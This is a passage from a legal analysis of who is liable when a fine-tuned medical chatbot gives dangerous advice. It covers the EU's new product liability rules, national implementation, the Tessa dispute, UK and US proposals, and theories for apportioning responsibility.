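The last presumption suits AI cases. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of difficulty, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. Showing that a defect is likely would be enough, so the patient may never need to trace the advice to particular training conversations.

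The duty to disclose covers only evidence that is at the defendant's disposal. If a contractor deleted the training conversations for privacy reasons, its failure to produce them might not trigger the first presumption. The second could apply if a safety rule required the product to keep logs and it didn't. But the AI Act's logging duties have been postponed, which leaves a gap for chatbots launched before those duties start. The Directive doesn't harmonise disclosure by third parties, so if the patient sues only the health service, national law determines whether the contractor has to disclose its evidence.

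### Who pays how much

When several parties are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek a contribution from the others under national law. Suppose the award is €200,000 and the court divides it by the averaging method applied earlier to the joint effect of tuning and prompt. Tuning accounts for 7.75 of the 14.5 points by which the dangerous rate rose, or 53 per cent. The contractor's share would therefore be about €107,000 and the health service's about €93,000, but the health service would have to pay the full €200,000 if the contractor could not pay.

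That risk is real in this industry. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, notes that Character.AI has filed for bankruptcy. The manufacturer may also be unable to recover money from a small contractor because the Directive lets a small software maker agree in advance that the manufacturer who builds in its software won't seek a contribution from it. This agreement doesn't affect the patient.

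Warnings and disclaimers give a defendant little protection. A defendant cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, and a label such as "not medical advice" doesn't make an unsafe product safe. A court can reduce compensation if the patient was also at fault. Following the chatbot's advice would hardly count as fault, but ignoring a clear instruction to call an ambulance might.

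The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It excludes purely financial loss. A landlord fined after following advice from New York's MyCity chatbot would have no claim under such a rule, and neither would Moffatt. They would have to sue in negligence or contract.

### Contracts, and the Tessa dispute

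The contract between the health service and the contractor can't limit the patient's rights, but it largely determines who bears the final cost. Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so the health service has to recover its own losses through the contract. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) makes the same point about software sold between businesses, which is mostly outside the new rules.

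A 2023 dispute in the United States shows what happens when the contract is ambiguous. The National Eating Disorders Association, a charity, was closing its telephone helpline while offering a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had designed Tessa to lead people through a prevention programme with prewritten replies, and a company called Cass ran the chatbot. In May an activist reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. This ordinary dieting advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

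The charity took Tessa offline. Its chief executive said that Cass had added generative AI without telling the charity, which would not have approved it. The head of Cass replied that their contract allowed the upgrade. The dispute apparently never reached a court. Under the new EU rules, someone whose illness worsened could have claimed from both organisations, since Cass had modified the software and the charity had offered it under its own name. The two organisations would then have had to settle between themselves what their contract meant.

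The clinic's contract should name who may change the weights, the system prompt and the filters, and require notice and a new test before any change. It should also require the contractor to carry insurance, because a bankrupt contractor cannot keep a promise to reimburse the health service. The original developer's licence gives the contractor almost nothing to rely on, since common open-source licences offer the software "as is", without warranty.

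### Where the rules are still changing

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most countries were slow to pass them. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported about two months before the 9 December deadline that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The laws will differ slightly. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficulty of proof, which makes the presumption easier to use.

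If the national law implementing the directive is late, the patient might be able to use the new rules against the health service but not against the contractor. Claimants can sometimes rely on a sufficiently clear directive directly against a public body, and the EU court has applied this principle to a health authority. The contractor is a private company, and private companies don't normally owe duties under a directive until national law contains them.

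Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, makes claims over any AI system easier to prove but creates no new strict liability, according to another law firm's summary on Mondaq. A court can order both opponents and third parties to disclose logs and documentation, although a third party that refuses pays only €1,500 to €10,000. The court presumes a causal link if the damage derives from a breach of the AI Act, but this presumption will help few patients until the Act's high-risk duties start. The insurance rules are more immediately useful, because the claimant can require the other side to reveal its liability insurance within 30 days and can sue the insurer directly. The decree also makes it a crime to alter a high-risk system unlawfully in a way that endangers life.

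In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still reflects the old EU rules, and it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied online. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, opened on 8 October 2026, proposes to include software and AI systems however customers receive them. The Commission would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, and introduce a presumption of defect and a way to share risk where proof is exceptionally difficult. It expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, but Parliament would still have to act on them. Until then, a patient in England would have to rely mostly on negligence. Northern Ireland has to adopt the new EU rules under its trade arrangements.

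American law on those who modify models may also change. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as a developer is. This resembles the EU's approach and would raise the same difficulty with small tuning runs that have large effects.

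EU politicians disagree about whether the product rules are enough. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken a similar position on AI agents at a summit the week before.

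As LG München I pointed out, a person harmed by an AI system can use the AI Act only to complain to a supervisory authority, not to claim compensation. But the phone charger is a poor example to use in arguing for a further law, because the new Directive already covers software that injures someone. A further law would matter more for people who lose money, suffer discrimination or are harmed by a system during testing.

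### Theories for dividing responsibility

Statutes and cases do not settle how the parties should share the cost. The Brighter Side's *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes a proposal by Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis. He examines human decisions at five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care taken after launch. At each layer he asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how the law should divide responsibility.

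In the clinic's case, the contractor set the objective when it chose to train on the nurses' daytime replies instead of the emergency protocol. The health service decided how to deploy the model, including running it without a clinician at night, and apparently nobody read the transcripts after launch. The patient described the pain honestly. Hilbert doesn't claim this produces exact percentages, and he acknowledges that it is hard to separate joint contributions, get evidence from opaque systems, track later modifications and act quickly enough.

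A simpler rule would hold whoever controlled the model liable. This works well for hosted models, because one company can inspect, correct or withdraw them. With an open-weight model, it would let a developer avoid liability by giving up control, even if the developer knew of a danger when it released the weights. It is also unclear who would be liable when the contractor controls the weights and the health service controls the prompt.

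Others would make whoever benefits pay for the harm. The health service avoided paying a nurse to work at night, and the contractor earned a fee, so it seems fair that they should pay for accidents. But patients also benefited, because without the chatbot they might have had no advice after clinic hours. A developer that gave its model away may have gained little. If benefit were the only test, a public service that made no profit could pay less than a company that had done more to prevent harm.

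The ability to prevent harm seems the better guide to liability, because it assigns responsibility to those who could have made a difference with modest effort. The contractor could have compared the tuned model with the original, and the health service could have tested the finished chatbot with its own prompt. The original developer could not have tested conversations it never saw, but it could easily have published what tuning does to its model's safety behaviour. However, a party can only prevent harms it knows about, so under this principle it might choose not to look for them. Joint liability to the patient and disclosure duties reduce that temptation.

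Strict liability would go further by making AI developers pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, as tiger owners must in many countries. Supporters hope this would make companies take safety seriously without a regulator having to specify each measure. Kahn lists three objections: it might not work, it could hold back open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business.

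For locally tuned models, the second objection is the most serious. If developers had to pay for injuries caused by strangers' modifications, many would stop releasing weights, and district health services would lose the models they can run on their own machines. The third is also plausible, because a developer that must pay for a clinic's mistakes may prefer to run the clinic's chatbot itself. Both objections are weaker if strict liability falls on the party that offers the finished system to patients, as it largely does under the EU's new rules. This liability could still discourage small services from offering a chatbot in a minority language, so governments may need to help them with insurance or a compensation fund. The Directive already allows national funds for victims who can't get compensation from anyone liable.

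### The likely result for each party

These results assume that the clinic is in the EU, that national law contains the new rules, and that the replay test produced the invented figures given earlier.

| Party | Likely result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Health service | Liable to the patient in full, as manufacturer and probably in negligence | If a court classed the chatbot's answers as mere information, the patient would have to prove carelessness. If the service had bought a finished, branded chatbot, it would probably not be a manufacturer. |
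| Contractor | Also liable in full, then shares the cost with the health service | Its share would fall if the health service had concealed a dangerous prompt. As a modifier, it could escape if the untuned model had been equally dangerous. |
| Original developer | Probably not liable | It could be liable if it had supplied the model commercially and the dangerous advice was already common before tuning, or if it had run the tuning on its own servers. |
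| Host of the downloaded files | Very unlikely to be liable | It would be more exposed if it sold the model or ran the chatbot. |
| State, as regulator | Unlikely to be liable | A patient who lost a claim because the national law was late might be able to sue the state for the loss. |
| Patient | Keeps the full award | A court could reduce it if the patient had ignored a clear warning to call an ambulance. |
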